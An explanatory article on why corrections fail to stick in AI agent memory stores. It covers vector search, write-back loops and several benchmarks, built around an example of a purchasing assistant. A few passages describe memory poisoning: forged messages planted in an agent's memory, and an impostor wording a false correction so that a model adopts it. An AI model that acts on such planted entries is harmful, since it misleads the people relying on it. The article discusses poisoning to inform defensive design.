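# Why corrections fail to stick in agent memory and retrieval stores

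## How does an agent remember, and what does a correction change?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. The program sends the model a task, carries out the steps the model specifies, such as a web search or a file edit, and returns the results to the model until the work ends. Agents that work over days or months usually also have a memory, which is stored text that the agent can look up after the conversation it came from has ended. Each piece of stored text, such as a fact, a log line or a summary, is an *entry*. When a user corrects a wrong entry, the agent often keeps answering from the wrong version even though the right one is also in its memory. This happens largely because of how agents write and retrieve entries.

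### Why a language model needs outside memory

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The weights don't change while people use the model, whatever users tell it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as a function f(x) → ŷ, from an input x to an estimated output ŷ. The function keeps nothing between calls, so anything the model uses beyond its training must be in x. A chatbot can follow a conversation because the software sends the earlier messages with each new one.

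A model's input has a maximum length, called the context window, which engineers count in tokens (fragments of about four characters). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the 128,000-token window of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with a book of half a million words, which takes about 670,000 tokens. An agent that works for several days produces more text than that window holds. A bigger window helps within one session, but its contents do not automatically carry over to the next, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

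Users tend to call several different things "memory". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) separates parametric memory (what training left in the weights), contextual memory (whatever is in the context window now) and external memory (logs, user profiles and databases outside the model, from which software copies selected text into the input). A correction typed into a chat enters contextual memory at once, and the model can use it in its next reply. The next conversation starts without the correction unless something also writes it to external memory.

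External memory resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best passages. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that memory also requires decisions about what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. According to *Agent Memory* (2026), a document collection is usually ready before the first question arrives, whereas an agent's own activity keeps adding to its memory, summarising it and rewriting it. The model itself often edits this memory, whereas a company handbook has an editor who can fix a page.

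### From a sentence to an answer

Suppose an AI office assistant handles purchasing for a small firm. In January it stores the entry "Halden Paper invoices in dollars" about one of the firm's suppliers. Its monthly summaries for January, February and March repeat this in slightly different words. In April the bookkeeper tells the assistant once that Halden Paper invoices in euros. In May a colleague asks which currency Halden Paper invoices in.

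What the assistant answers depends first on how it writes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation turns events into candidate entries. Evolution fits them into what is already there, which may include merging duplicates or settling conflicts. The barest kind of formation is a set union:

new memory = old memory ∪ {latest observation}

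A union never removes anything, so if the assistant only takes a union, the bookkeeper's remark becomes the fifth statement about Halden's currency and the four statements in favour of dollars remain.

When an agent saves a memory also matters a little. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, distinguishes in its documentation between writing memories during an interaction with the user and writing them later in the background. Background writing keeps the agent fast, but a new conversation that starts before the correction is saved will not have it.

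The assistant next needs a way to find the entry again. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and texts on related subjects get embeddings that are close together. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* lists a default length of 1,536 numbers for one of the company's models. A *vector store* is a database that stores each entry with its embedding, often with fields for the date or source, and finds entries by how close their embeddings are.

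When the colleague asks her question in May, the same embedding model converts the question into numbers. The software then compares the question's embedding q with the embedding e of each entry. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one pictures them as arrows:

cos(q, e) = (q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + qₙeₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖e‖)

The top line multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the products. On the bottom line, ‖q‖ is the length of the arrow q, √(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²), and ‖e‖ is the length of e, calculated the same way. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the top line alone gives the result.

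Three invented numbers per text are enough to show the arithmetic. The question has the embedding (2, 1, 2), whose length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The embeddings of the entries below also have length 3, so each sum of products is divided by 3 × 3 = 9.

| Entry | Embedding | Sum of products | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Halden Paper invoices in dollars" (January) | (2, 2, 1) | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 0.89 |
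| "Halden Paper invoices in euros" (April) | (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 0.89 |
| March summary, with a line on Halden's dollar invoices | (3, 0, 0) | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 | 0.67 |
| "The office lease runs until June" | (2, −2, −1) | 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 | 0.00 |

The software sorts the entries by score and returns the k highest, the *top-k*. With k = 2, it returns both contradictory entries. With k = 3, it also returns the March summary, and entries that list dollars outnumber those that list euros two to one. With k = 1, it returns only one of the tied entries, and the formula doesn't account for an entry's date or truth. Real embeddings rarely tie exactly, but both versions name the supplier in the question. Murshed (2026) observes in *StaleBench* that similarity search therefore matches an old and a new version of a fact about equally well.

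Finally, the software pastes the top-k entries into the model's input, next to the question, and the model answers from them. In this role the model is called the *reader*. It receives only those entries from the store, so if k is five, the sixth-ranked entry has no effect on the answer.

The process does not stop at the answer. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the whole cycle as a pair of equations, here in slightly simplified notation:

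aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input xₜ, reads from its memory Mₜ using the search R, and chooses an action aₜ in light of its goals gₜ. The update U then produces the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, and whatever feedback oₜ and reward rₜ followed. The action appears in both lines because it depends on what the agent reads and affects what the agent will read later. If the assistant tells the colleague "dollars" and then files a note of that conversation, the memory gains another entry containing the error. Storing the agent's own answers, summaries or paraphrases in this way is *write-back*, and an entry that the agent wrote from earlier ones is a *derived entry*. Du warns that, because of this loop, one bad write can pollute a memory for many steps.

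### What each kind of store does with a correction

A vector store files each record under an ID unrelated to the record's meaning. In the vector database Chroma, every new record needs its own ID. If the assistant files the bookkeeper's sentence under a new ID, the store keeps both versions. If it tries to add the sentence under the January entry's ID, Chroma ignores the new record without raising an error. Overwriting the entry takes a separate command, which also looks up the record by its ID. So something must first work out that a remark about euros concerns the January record. This is *same-fact detection*, and memory products such as Mem0 and Graphiti have their own mechanisms for it.

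Other systems keep an append-only log, a file where the software adds new lines but never changes old ones. A chat transcript is one example. A correction goes in as a new line and the old one stays legible, as in an accountant's ledger. The history stays complete, but it does not show which line is valid now. *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) states this limit for append-only histories in general.

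*PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes a way around this in a memory system for coding agents. The agent normally reads a summary that the software regenerates from the log after every write, rather than the raw log itself. If a new decision has a field with the ID of the earlier decision it replaces, the old decision stays in the log but drops out of the summary. Marking an old entry as replaced, with or without deleting it, is called *supersession*. Whoever records the new decision must supply the ID, because the software does not infer it from the wording. If they leave it out, both decisions remain in the summary.

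Editable notes come closest to what most people would expect of a correction. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude models a directory of text files that they can view, create, edit and delete. To change a fact, the model supplies the old wording and the new wording. The edit succeeds only if the old wording appears in the file exactly as given, and only once. A search for "Halden Paper invoices in dollars" will miss the line "Halden bills us in USD". The model gets an error message and can try again. But a successful edit changes only one passage in one file, and the assistant has to correct its January note and three summaries.

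How an agent divides its notes also affects what it does with new information. LangChain contrasts a single profile, which the model rewrites each time, with a collection of many small documents. A profile leaves less room for two versions of a fact, but rewriting it becomes more error-prone as it grows. With a collection, it is easier for the model to write a new document than to reconcile the new information with an old one. According to LangChain, some models tend to insert too much and others to update too much. An agent whose model inserts too much would most likely leave January's entry unchanged.

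Rolling summaries, in which the agent condenses its history and later condenses the result, can also lose corrections. Du observes that each pass drops rare details, even important ones. A correction made once is therefore more likely to be dropped than the error it corrects, which has been repeated three times, once a month. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), adds that a mistaken conclusion can stay in the summary after the text that supported it has gone.

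Ordinary databases have long handled a version of this problem by keeping the old record, marking it as replaced, and answering from the current one. *MoM* (2026) gives three reasons why this solution does not transfer directly to agents. An agent has to extract the key that identifies a record from loose language, because it lacks the fixed keys of a customer database. The model that writes the records makes mistakes, unlike a database transaction, which does what its code specifies. And the reader has room for only a few entries, so it cannot scan the whole store for a later version.

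### Three ways for an entry to be wrong

"Halden Paper invoices in dollars" may need correcting for quite different reasons, and the stored text looks the same whichever applies.

Perhaps Halden did invoice in dollars until it switched in April. The January entry is then *outdated*, meaning that it was true when the assistant wrote it but a newer fact has since replaced it. Giving the entry an end date is better than deleting it, because anyone who checks the February invoice still needs it.

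Perhaps the assistant misread a price list and Halden never invoiced in dollars. An entry that was never true is an *erroneous entry*, and giving it an end date would falsely record that it was once true. Honest errors like this can arise in ordinary use. In an example from AAIF, a user picks the programming language Python for one prototype, and an agent may wrongly record this as a lasting preference. A summariser authorised to edit the memory can also turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact, as Lin and colleagues note in their security survey.

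Somebody may also have planted the entry, for example by sending the assistant a forged message so that payments would go to the wrong account. Security researchers call this *memory poisoning*. A planted falsehood is also an erroneous entry, but its author wants it to last and may have worded it to make that more likely. The planted statement might even be the one from April, since the two sentences don't show whether the bookkeeper or an impostor sent the later one.

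A simple rule that handles one of these possibilities can fail on another. "The newest statement wins" works for a real change of currency, and for a misreading if the person who knows better speaks last, but if April's message is the forgery, the rule accepts it. Du recommends that systems also record who said what and rank a user's statement above the agent's own inference. AAIF likewise cautions that a recent speculative note should not displace an older decision that someone approved. Both suggestions depend on *provenance*, the record of where an entry came from and which entries it rests on. They help against the assistant's own misreadings, but much less against an impostor whom the assistant takes for the bookkeeper.

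### Where a correction can lose

Even if the bookkeeper is genuine and her correction is right, it can fail when the assistant writes it to memory, when the assistant searches, or when the reader answers. Murshed distinguishes these three points of failure. The correction can also fail later, through entries that the assistant had derived from the old entry.

The assistant may not recognise the remark as a correction. "The paper people want euros now" contains neither Halden's name nor the word "invoice". Unless the software connects the remark with the January entry, it stores a new fact about "the paper people" and leaves the old entry active.

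A correction that reaches the store may still not reach the reader. Four entries supporting dollars compete with one supporting euros for a limited number of places, k. If k is three, and the January entry and two of the summaries score higher than the euro entry, the euro entry is not retrieved. This failure is easy to miss because anyone who inspected the store would find the correction there.

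Du notes that agents sometimes ignore retrieved records or use them inconsistently. A reader that receives "dollars" twice and "euros" once has to choose between them, possibly without dates, and may take the repetition as confirmation. Dos Santos Filho identifies this risk for agents that share a memory, where one agent's repetition of a statement can be mistaken for new evidence. In the assistant's case, both "dollars" entries come from a single sentence from January.

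Even a reader that always prefers the euro entry can answer wrongly when a question does not involve it. Suppose the assistant concluded in February, from the January entry, that the firm should hold a dollar balance for Halden's summer deliveries, and stored that advice. In June someone asks how many dollars to buy. The search returns the February advice, which closely matches the question and does not mention invoices. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) starts from this situation, in which someone has corrected the source fact but a conclusion drawn from it remains in memory. Deleting the January entry would not stop the firm from buying the dollars, because the advice is a separate entry with its own text and embedding.

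## Why can an outdated entry compete with its correction on equal terms?

Suppose the purchasing assistant's memory held only two entries: "Halden Paper invoices in dollars" from January and "Halden Paper invoices in euros" from April. No summary repeats the old entry, no advice depends on it, and the new entry is true. Even then, similarity search returns the old entry first about half the time, and a reader that receives both may still answer "dollars".

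### A question leaves out its answer

The question "Which currency does Halden Paper invoice in?" contains the supplier's name and the word "currency", but not the name of any currency. Murshed calls such questions value-agnostic and gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan. An agent stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and then someone asks which team Sagan plays for now. Both entries match the question's mention of Sagan and his team. They differ only in the team's name, which isn't in the question because the person asking doesn't know it.

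The artificial embeddings that Murshed generates for controlled tests show why this leads to a tie. In slightly simplified form, each entry's embedding x combines an arrow k for the subject with an arrow v for the value:

x = (k + g·v) / ‖k + g·v‖

Both arrows have length 1, and g sets how far a change of value moves the embedding. The question's embedding is k alone. If v is at right angles to k, the bottom line equals √(1 + g²), and the cosine between question and entry is

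cos(k, x) = 1 / √(1 + g²)

The formula no longer contains the value v, so with g = 0.5, the entries for dollars and euros both score 0.89, as would an entry for any other currency. In real embeddings, the two arrows are rarely at exact right angles, so one version scores slightly higher, but the difference doesn't depend on which version is current.

Including the word "now" in a question does little to favor the newer entry, because neither entry states when it was true. Stores usually keep the date in a separate field, which the embedding model never receives. Even if the date were in the text, the model might not use it well, because according to *TEMPS* (2026), developers do not train the encoders behind this kind of search to make temporal distinctions. In an example from *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a policy changes from "30 days" to "60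 days", and a question about the policy matches both versions almost identically.

An embedding doesn't capture whether a statement is true, because the embedding model computes it from the text alone. A genuine statement and a forged one with the same wording get the same embedding.

### Corrections phrased as denials

The bookkeeper might instead have said that Halden Paper does not invoice in dollars. Her sentence would contradict the January entry but share most of its words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of how little a negation can change an embedding. Two long sentences about scholarship funding that differed only by the words "very well" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

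*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) measured this weakness in document search, using 2,556 pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. According to one document in a pair, cheaper steel replaced nickel in coins everywhere except the United States and Canada; according to the other, it did so in those countries too. Each document comes with a question that it alone answers, and a search model gets a pair right only if it ranks the right document first for both questions. Random ranking would get 25% of pairs right. No embedding model of the kind that vector stores use scored above 12%. These models did worse than chance because they tended to rank the same document first for both questions. The test is harder than everyday search in one respect, because the question writers could not use words that appeared in only one of the two documents.

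Embedding models have improved since then. On the same test, *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) measured 22.6% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 39% for GritLM, the best embedding model tried. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 77.3% as a reranker, a model that reads the question and the candidate texts together, then ranks the texts. A reranker can compare the "not" in an entry with the question, whereas an embedding model must turn the entry into numbers before anyone has asked a question. But a reranker can only reorder entries that the first search has found.

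A larger test from late 2026 suggests that the weakness persists. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to edit documents so that they supported the opposite of one original claim. In one, a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" became "often remains elevated". This produced about 63,000 pairs. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the characters, the embedding models Qwen3 and Jina scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. BM25, an older method that scores texts by the question words they contain and gives rare words more weight, scored the original higher in 84%. BM25 separates the two versions better, but if the edited version were the correction in an agent's memory, BM25 would usually rank the error above it. The pairs are also imperfect, since one of the two people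 who checked a sample of 120 judged that only 58% of the edited documents had stopped supporting the original claim.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) argues that simple comparisons exaggerate how poorly embeddings register negation. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but they restate it in new words. In the paper's examples, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while faithful restatements shared about 6%. Without a control for this difference, reversals appeared to move the embedding less than restatements in all 180 comparisons. With the control, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36. Embeddings therefore do register negation, but shared wording can easily hide the effect.

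No wording guarantees that the bookkeeper's correction will outrank the error. If she repeats the old sentence with "not" added, the correction scores almost the same as the error. If she says "the paper people want euros now", the correction is further from the question and will probably rank lower. "Halden Paper invoices in euros, not dollars" has no clear advantage in the search either, but a reader that receives it can at least tell that the other entry is wrong.

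### How often the old version comes first

Murshed's benchmark, StaleBench, measures the problem on real facts from Wikidata, a public database. Wikidata records the years in which each value was correct, so the label "current" does not depend on any search score. Murshed selected 892 facts that had a single value in each year from 2010 to 2020 and changed at least once. They cover nine relations, including sports teams, employers, political parties and heads of government. Murshed used 424 to tune the settings and 468 for the test.

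A memory system receives statements about these facts in the order in which they became true. It then answers one question per fact, such as which team a player currently plays for. The first result can be *current*, *stale* (the right fact with an outdated value) or a *miss* (a different fact). Murshed also counts *contamination*, the share of questions for which the top five entries contain both the current and an outdated version. A top five with only outdated versions counts as uncontaminated, so Murshed always reports contamination together with how often the search found the current version.

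| Search method | Current first | Stale first | Miss first | Contaminated top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 0.400 | 0.592 | 0.009 | 0.991 |
| Similarity search | 0.464 | 0.530 | 0.006 | 0.974 |
| Similarity plus a bonus for recent entries | 0.784 | 0.203 | 0.013 | 0.936 |
| Similarity, with the top two sorted by date | 0.925 | 0.049 | 0.026 | 0.974 |

Similarity search almost always found the right fact, but it ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time and the current version first only 46% of the time. This was no better than picking a version at random, which would have put the current one first about 48% of the time because the store held slightly more than two versions per fact.

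An outdated entry has an advantage when the correction uses a shorter name for the subject. In one variant of the test, the first statement and the question used the subject's full name, such as "Marcelo Ebrard", while later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard", wherever the subject had one. Similarity search then ranked the current version first 11% of the time and an outdated one first 87% of the time. People tend to give the full name of a person or company once and use a shorter one afterwards, so their corrections tend to use the shorter name.

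One remedy is to use dates to favor newer entries. The method in the third row of the table adds a bonus of λ·dᵃᵍᵉ to an entry's similarity. λ sets the size of the bonus, and d is below 1, so the bonus shrinks as the entry ages. Sorting by date is just as simple and works better. The software takes the two most similar entries and puts the newer one first, which raised the share of first results that were current from 0.464 to 0.925.

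The gain was smaller for facts that had changed more often. Sorting by date put the current version first for 97% of the 423 facts with two versions, but for only 53% of the 45 facts with three or more. The two most similar entries can both be outdated, leaving no current version to move up. Taking more candidates would help with these facts, but it would also let in newer entries about other matters. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns of this risk in sorting retrieved entries by when they entered the store.

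### A better first result and a worse answer

Murshed then gave the top five entries, without dates, to two models, the small open Qwen2.5 14B and the larger GLM-4.6. With plain similarity search, Qwen answered 0.558 of the questions correctly. Sorting by date lowered its accuracy to 0.329, even though it put the current version first far more often. GLM-4.6's accuracy rose slightly, from 0.611 to 0.677. Without any entries, the two models scored 0.088 and 0.244, so they were not answering mainly from what they learned in training.

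The order of the entries explains much of Qwen's loss. Murshed tested this by giving the readers hand-built sets of entries. Qwen's accuracy was 0.991 with only the current statement, 0.850 with one outdated statement before it, and 0.314 with the outdated statement after it. Qwen mostly repeated whichever value it read last. Software usually puts the best match at the top and the question at the bottom, so moving the current version to the top leaves the outdated one closer to the question. When Murshed reversed the list, Qwen's accuracy with date sorting rose from 0.329 to 0.703.

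GLM-4.6 was much less sensitive to order, but a single outdated statement still cut its accuracy from 0.987 to 0.637 or 0.592, depending on which statement came first. A developer could order the statements to suit one model, but that would not remove the conflict for another.

The clearest evidence comes from two memory systems that returned the same first entry for all 468 questions. Both identified the subject of the question and ranked entries about it from newest to oldest. One kept every version, so older versions filled the lower ranks, while the other overwrote each version when the next arrived. Both ranked the current version first for 98.9% of the questions, but Qwen answered 98.3% correctly using the store that overwrote and 32.7% using the store that kept everything. GLM-4.6 answered 97.9% and 68.4% correctly, respectively.

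Since the first entry was always the same, the lower four must account for the difference. Outdated versions were probably not the only cause, because overwriting also freed places for entries about other facts. The hand-built sets did not have this side effect, and one outdated statement did a similar amount of damage there. A developer who checked only whether the right entry came first would have rated the two systems equally.

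### When dates help and when they do not

Murshed repeated the reader tests with the year shown beside each statement. The gap in reader accuracy within the pair nearly disappeared, as this table shows.

| Entries in the top five | Qwen, no dates | Qwen, dates | GLM, no dates | GLM, dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 0.558 | 0.959 | 0.611 | 0.957 |
| Similarity, with the top two sorted by date | 0.329 | 0.957 | 0.677 | 0.944 |
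| Newest first, old versions kept | 0.327 | 0.983 | 0.684 | 0.957 |
| Newest first, old versions overwritten | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.972 |

When the reader could see the dates, plain similarity search did as well as sorting by date. For a store with reliable dates, showing them to the reader is the remedy in StaleBench that takes the least work, because it doesn't require deleting entries or deciding which ones concern the same fact.

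Some stores record when software last wrote an entry but not when the fact held, which is what the reader needs to know. Mem0, for example, returned only creation and update times in the versions that Murshed tested. If the purchasing assistant scans Halden's January price list in May, the entry about dollars gets a May date and looks newer than the bookkeeper's correction.

Dates can also be wrong, for instance after a faulty import or when a computer's clock is off. When Murshed shuffled the dates among the statements, sorting by date put the current version first for only 48.4% of the questions, hardly better than plain similarity search. Murshed did not give the readers shuffled dates, but a reader that relies on them should have the same problem.

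Overwriting avoids this dependence on dates but relies on the order in which statements arrive. In another test, Murshed reversed the arrival order of the last two versions for a quarter of the facts. In a store that overwrites, the share of first results that were current fell from 0.972 to 0.729. An old report that arrives late replaces the newer one, and the top five results then contain no contradiction that might alert the reader. Sorting by date was unaffected because the dates were still right. The safer remedy therefore depends on whether a developer trusts the dates or the order of arrival.

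Even correct dates don't help against a forged correction, because the forgery is the newest entry. StaleBench doesn't cover this case, since all its statements were true when they arrived.

### Taking a statement back

StaleBench also excludes explicit retractions, in which someone says an earlier statement was wrong. Every change in its test supplies a new value. The bookkeeper might instead write in May, "Scrap what I said about euros." That message is the newest entry on the subject, but it doesn't contain the right currency. The assistant has to work out which statement she is withdrawing and go back to the one before it.

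*MoM* describes a test of this on 140 chains of statements, in which a mistaken update replaced a first value with a second and a later message called the second value wrong without repeating the first. After accepting the mistaken update, the memory system always recovered the first value if it had kept it and never did if it had deleted it. Keeping the old value is not enough by itself. Graphiti kept it, marked as invalid, but never recovered it because it had no operation for making an invalid entry valid again.

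*Fortunate Recall* (2026) proves that a store cannot handle retractions if it records only whether a statement is present or absent. A question about what is currently true should be answered without the retracted statement, but a question about what was retracted needs it. If the store keeps the statement unmarked, it gets the first question wrong, and if it deletes the statement, it gets the second wrong. When both kinds of question are equally common, such a store is wrong half the time. It needs a third state, "retracted", and the search has to take that state into account. In the paper's retraction test, the memory systems Mem0 and Memory-R1 gave made-up answers about 90% of the time.

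### Corrections that the reader receives but does not use

Showing the year was enough for both readers in StaleBench. But in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) found a reader that often chose the outdated version even though its instructions explained which one was newer. In their benchmark of numbered, invented facts, a higher number replaces a lower one. For example, an early statement might say that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one that Thomas Kyd did, so Kyd is the right answer in the benchmark.

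The first experiment varied how much text the reader received. The search found the newest statement for all 100 questions at every setting. But as the limit rose from 64 to 512 tokens, or from about four statements to 34, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 45% to 32%. Most errors occurred on the 74 questions whose fact had changed. For those questions, the outdated statement was already among the first few, so the extra text seems to have made an existing conflict harder to resolve.

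A second experiment kept the amount of text the same. For each of the 74 questions, the reader received the newest statement and three unrelated ones, and it answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version reduced accuracy to 44.6%, and all 41 errors gave the outdated value. The newer and larger Qwen3 14B fell only to 87.8%, but all nine of its errors also gave the outdated value.

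The invented facts may have made the task unusually hard, because the outdated values often match what a model learned in training, such as that Beaumarchais wrote the original play. Poikarayil and colleagues say they cannot separate this familiarity from the effect of an outdated entry. But familiarity alone was not enough to produce the outdated answer, since both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when the entry naming Beaumarchais was absent.

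Agents that carry out tasks show a similar problem. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested agents that use software tools over several sessions. For example, a customer and an agent might agree on a refund in one session and change the amount in the next, and the agent has to pay it in a later session. When an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini searched its memory by embedding, the retrieved text included the latest value in 55 of these later sessions. The agent acted on that value in 30 of them and failed to in the other 25, which Mishra and Mishra report as an "ignore rate" of 45%.

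The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because software counted a value as used only if it appeared in the commands the agent sent to its tools. A person who checked 100 cases agreed with the software on 93. In the other seven, the agent had used the value but the software missed it, typically because the agent had written it in another format.

The same study suggests that these agents could often work out which value was current if their memory preserved the order of events. Agents that received the full transcripts of earlier sessions also saw both values, yet they completed 95% to 100% of the tasks with changed facts, depending on the type of work. Agents that used embedding search completed 35% to 70%. Agents with a store that overwrote old facts completed 75% to 100%, but adding embedding search to that store lowered the range to 50% to 80%, because the search brought back outdated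 values that the store had removed.

Preferences that a user has changed cause the same difficulty. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents rely too heavily on what a user once said. With Mem0 as the memory and Qwen3 8B as the reader, accuracy was 53% when the search returned only the updated preference and 26% when it returned the old one as well. These figures come from different sets of questions, so the outdated entry may not account for the whole difference. With another memory system, A-Mem, the search returned both versions for nearly every question, and Qwen3 8B answered 24% correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger reader, reached 73% with A-Mem, so a better model evidently helps but does not eliminate the errors.

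Xiang and colleagues also tried simple instructions on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer reduced performance by an average of 10 to 28 percentage points across the benchmark's tasks. Warning the model to use memories only when appropriate, without identifying which entries to distrust, helped when a memory conflicted with other evidence, but it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the agent was supposed to use what it remembered about the user.

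The wording of the correction may matter more. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B an outdated text with a correction beside it. The questions required the model to combine two facts, and Shepard kept only those it answered correctly from the corrected text and wrongly from the outdated one. The model used a single, realistically worded correction for about a third of the questions. It used the correction more than nine times in ten when the correction named the question it answered, but one time in ten when the correction was only a labelled value, such as "Updated value: euros".

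This evidence suggests the bookkeeper would do better to write "The currency in which Halden Paper invoices is euros" than "Correction: euros". But Shepard also tried false values in wording that named the question, and the model adopted them nearly as readily as true ones. An impostor who can guess the colleague's question could therefore use the same wording.

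## How does a single error multiply inside an agent's memory?

In StaleBench, an outdated entry usually competed with a single newer one. When an agent stores its own answers, an error can become much more likely to be retrieved, because each time the agent repeats the error, it may add another copy to memory.

### From one entry to seven

Suppose the purchasing assistant writes no monthly summaries but keeps a note of every question it answers. Its memory starts with the January entry, "Halden Paper invoices in dollars". Before the bookkeeper's correction in April, colleagues ask six times which currency Halden invoices in, and each time the same steps follow:

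1. The search returns the January entry and any earlier notes on the question.
2. The reader answers "dollars".
3. The assistant stores a note, such as "A colleague asked which currency Halden Paper invoices in. Answer: dollars."
4. The next search finds both the January entry and the new note.

After six rounds, seven entries support dollars. They belong to one *source family*, the set of all entries that descend from the same original statement, however they are worded. Nobody has looked at an invoice in the meantime, so the seven entries contain no more evidence than the first one did.

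The bookkeeper's sentence then becomes the eighth entry, and the search returns only five. If the eight entries ranked in random order, the search would return hers five times in eight, or 63% of the time. If the January entry were the only other one, the search would always return hers. In general, under random ranking, a correction competing with m old entries for k places has a k/(m + 1) chance of being returned when m is at least k. With twenty old entries and five places, that chance is 24%.

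The real odds are probably worse than random, because the notes repeat the question almost word for word and so closely match the next question. If five of the six notes outrank the bookkeeper's sentence, all five entries the reader receives support dollars. It answers "dollars" again, and the assistant files another note.

Developers can have good reasons to build an agent this way. Mem0 says its new algorithm only adds entries, so that the memory keeps a full history of what changed. The algorithm also treats facts the agent states as "first-class", because a user may later need to know that the agent booked a flight for March 3. The same rule would store the assistant's statement that Halden invoices in dollars.

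A copy can also sound more certain than its source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested Mem0 and LangMem, a memory tool from LangChain, and found that both rewrote hedged remarks as statements of fact. If someone said in January that Halden "probably" invoices in dollars, the stored entry might leave out "probably", and the later notes would copy the confident version.

### The Memory Echo experiment

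*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this loop on 190 questions from four public test sets. Each question started with a wrong answer borrowed from another question in the same set. For example, the right answer to "What was grandma's gift to Caroline?" was a necklace, and the borrowed answer was "7 years".

The experiment ran every question through four memory frameworks (A-MEM, Mem0, CoM and LangMem) with three different histories. In the first, the memory stored the wrong answer once. In the second, the software also searched for that answer six times without writing anything. In the third, the write-back history, it added a new entry derived from the wrong answer after each of the six searches. All three histories then received the same correction, followed by 30 searches that added nothing to the memory. Finally, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered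 each question from the retrieved entries, and GPT-5.6 judged the answers.

To measure how much of a search result the old source family occupies, Li and colleagues define *Echo Density*:

ED = (w₁b₁s₁ + w₂b₂s₂ + … + wₙbₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here n is the number of retrieved entries. For the entry at rank r, bᵣ is 1 if it descends from the old answer and 0 if it does not. The similarity sᵣ is the cosine between that entry and the original wrong entry, with negative values set to 0. The weight wᵣ = 1/log₂(r + 1) makes higher ranks count for more. Suppose old entries with a similarity of 1 take ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the correction takes rank 4:

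| Rank | Entry | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | Old | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 3 | Old | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | Correction | 0.431 | 0 |
| 5 | Old | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Total | | 2.949 | 2.518 |

The density is 2.518/2.949, or about 0.85. If the correction moved up to first place and old entries filled the other four, the density would still be 0.66. A high density therefore doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, because the entries given to the reader may include the correction.

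Searching six times without writing produced the same results as the history that stored the wrong answer once, so the table combines the two as "no write-back".

| | A-MEM | Mem0 | CoM | LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density before correction, no write-back | 0.390 | 0.402 | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| Density before correction, write-back | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| Correction retrieved, no write-back | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
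| Correction retrieved, write-back | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.688 | 0.797 |
| Accuracy after correction, no write-back | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Accuracy after correction, write-back | 0.684 | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.674 |

The correction worked almost perfectly without write-back, but with write-back about a third of the answers were wrong, and the reader gave the old answer to 20% to 23% of the questions. Crowding explains many of these errors, because the search missed the correction for 20% of the questions in three frameworks and for 31% in CoM. But the search found the correction more often than the reader answered correctly, so the reader must sometimes have received the right answer and not used it.

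The old entries also stayed in the search results. In A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem, the density was 0.660 at the first of the 30 later searches and 0.654 at the last, and it stayed between 0.651 and 0.667 throughout. CoM's density was always slightly higher.

### How much did the procedure decide in advance?

Three different products would not normally produce the same density to three decimal places, but the example cases from Li and colleagues suggest why these did. Each memory began with the wrong answer and a few filler entries stating that they contained no answer to the question. The search returned four entries with the wrong answer ranked first, and a single old entry ranked first of four has a density of 1/2.562, or 0.39.

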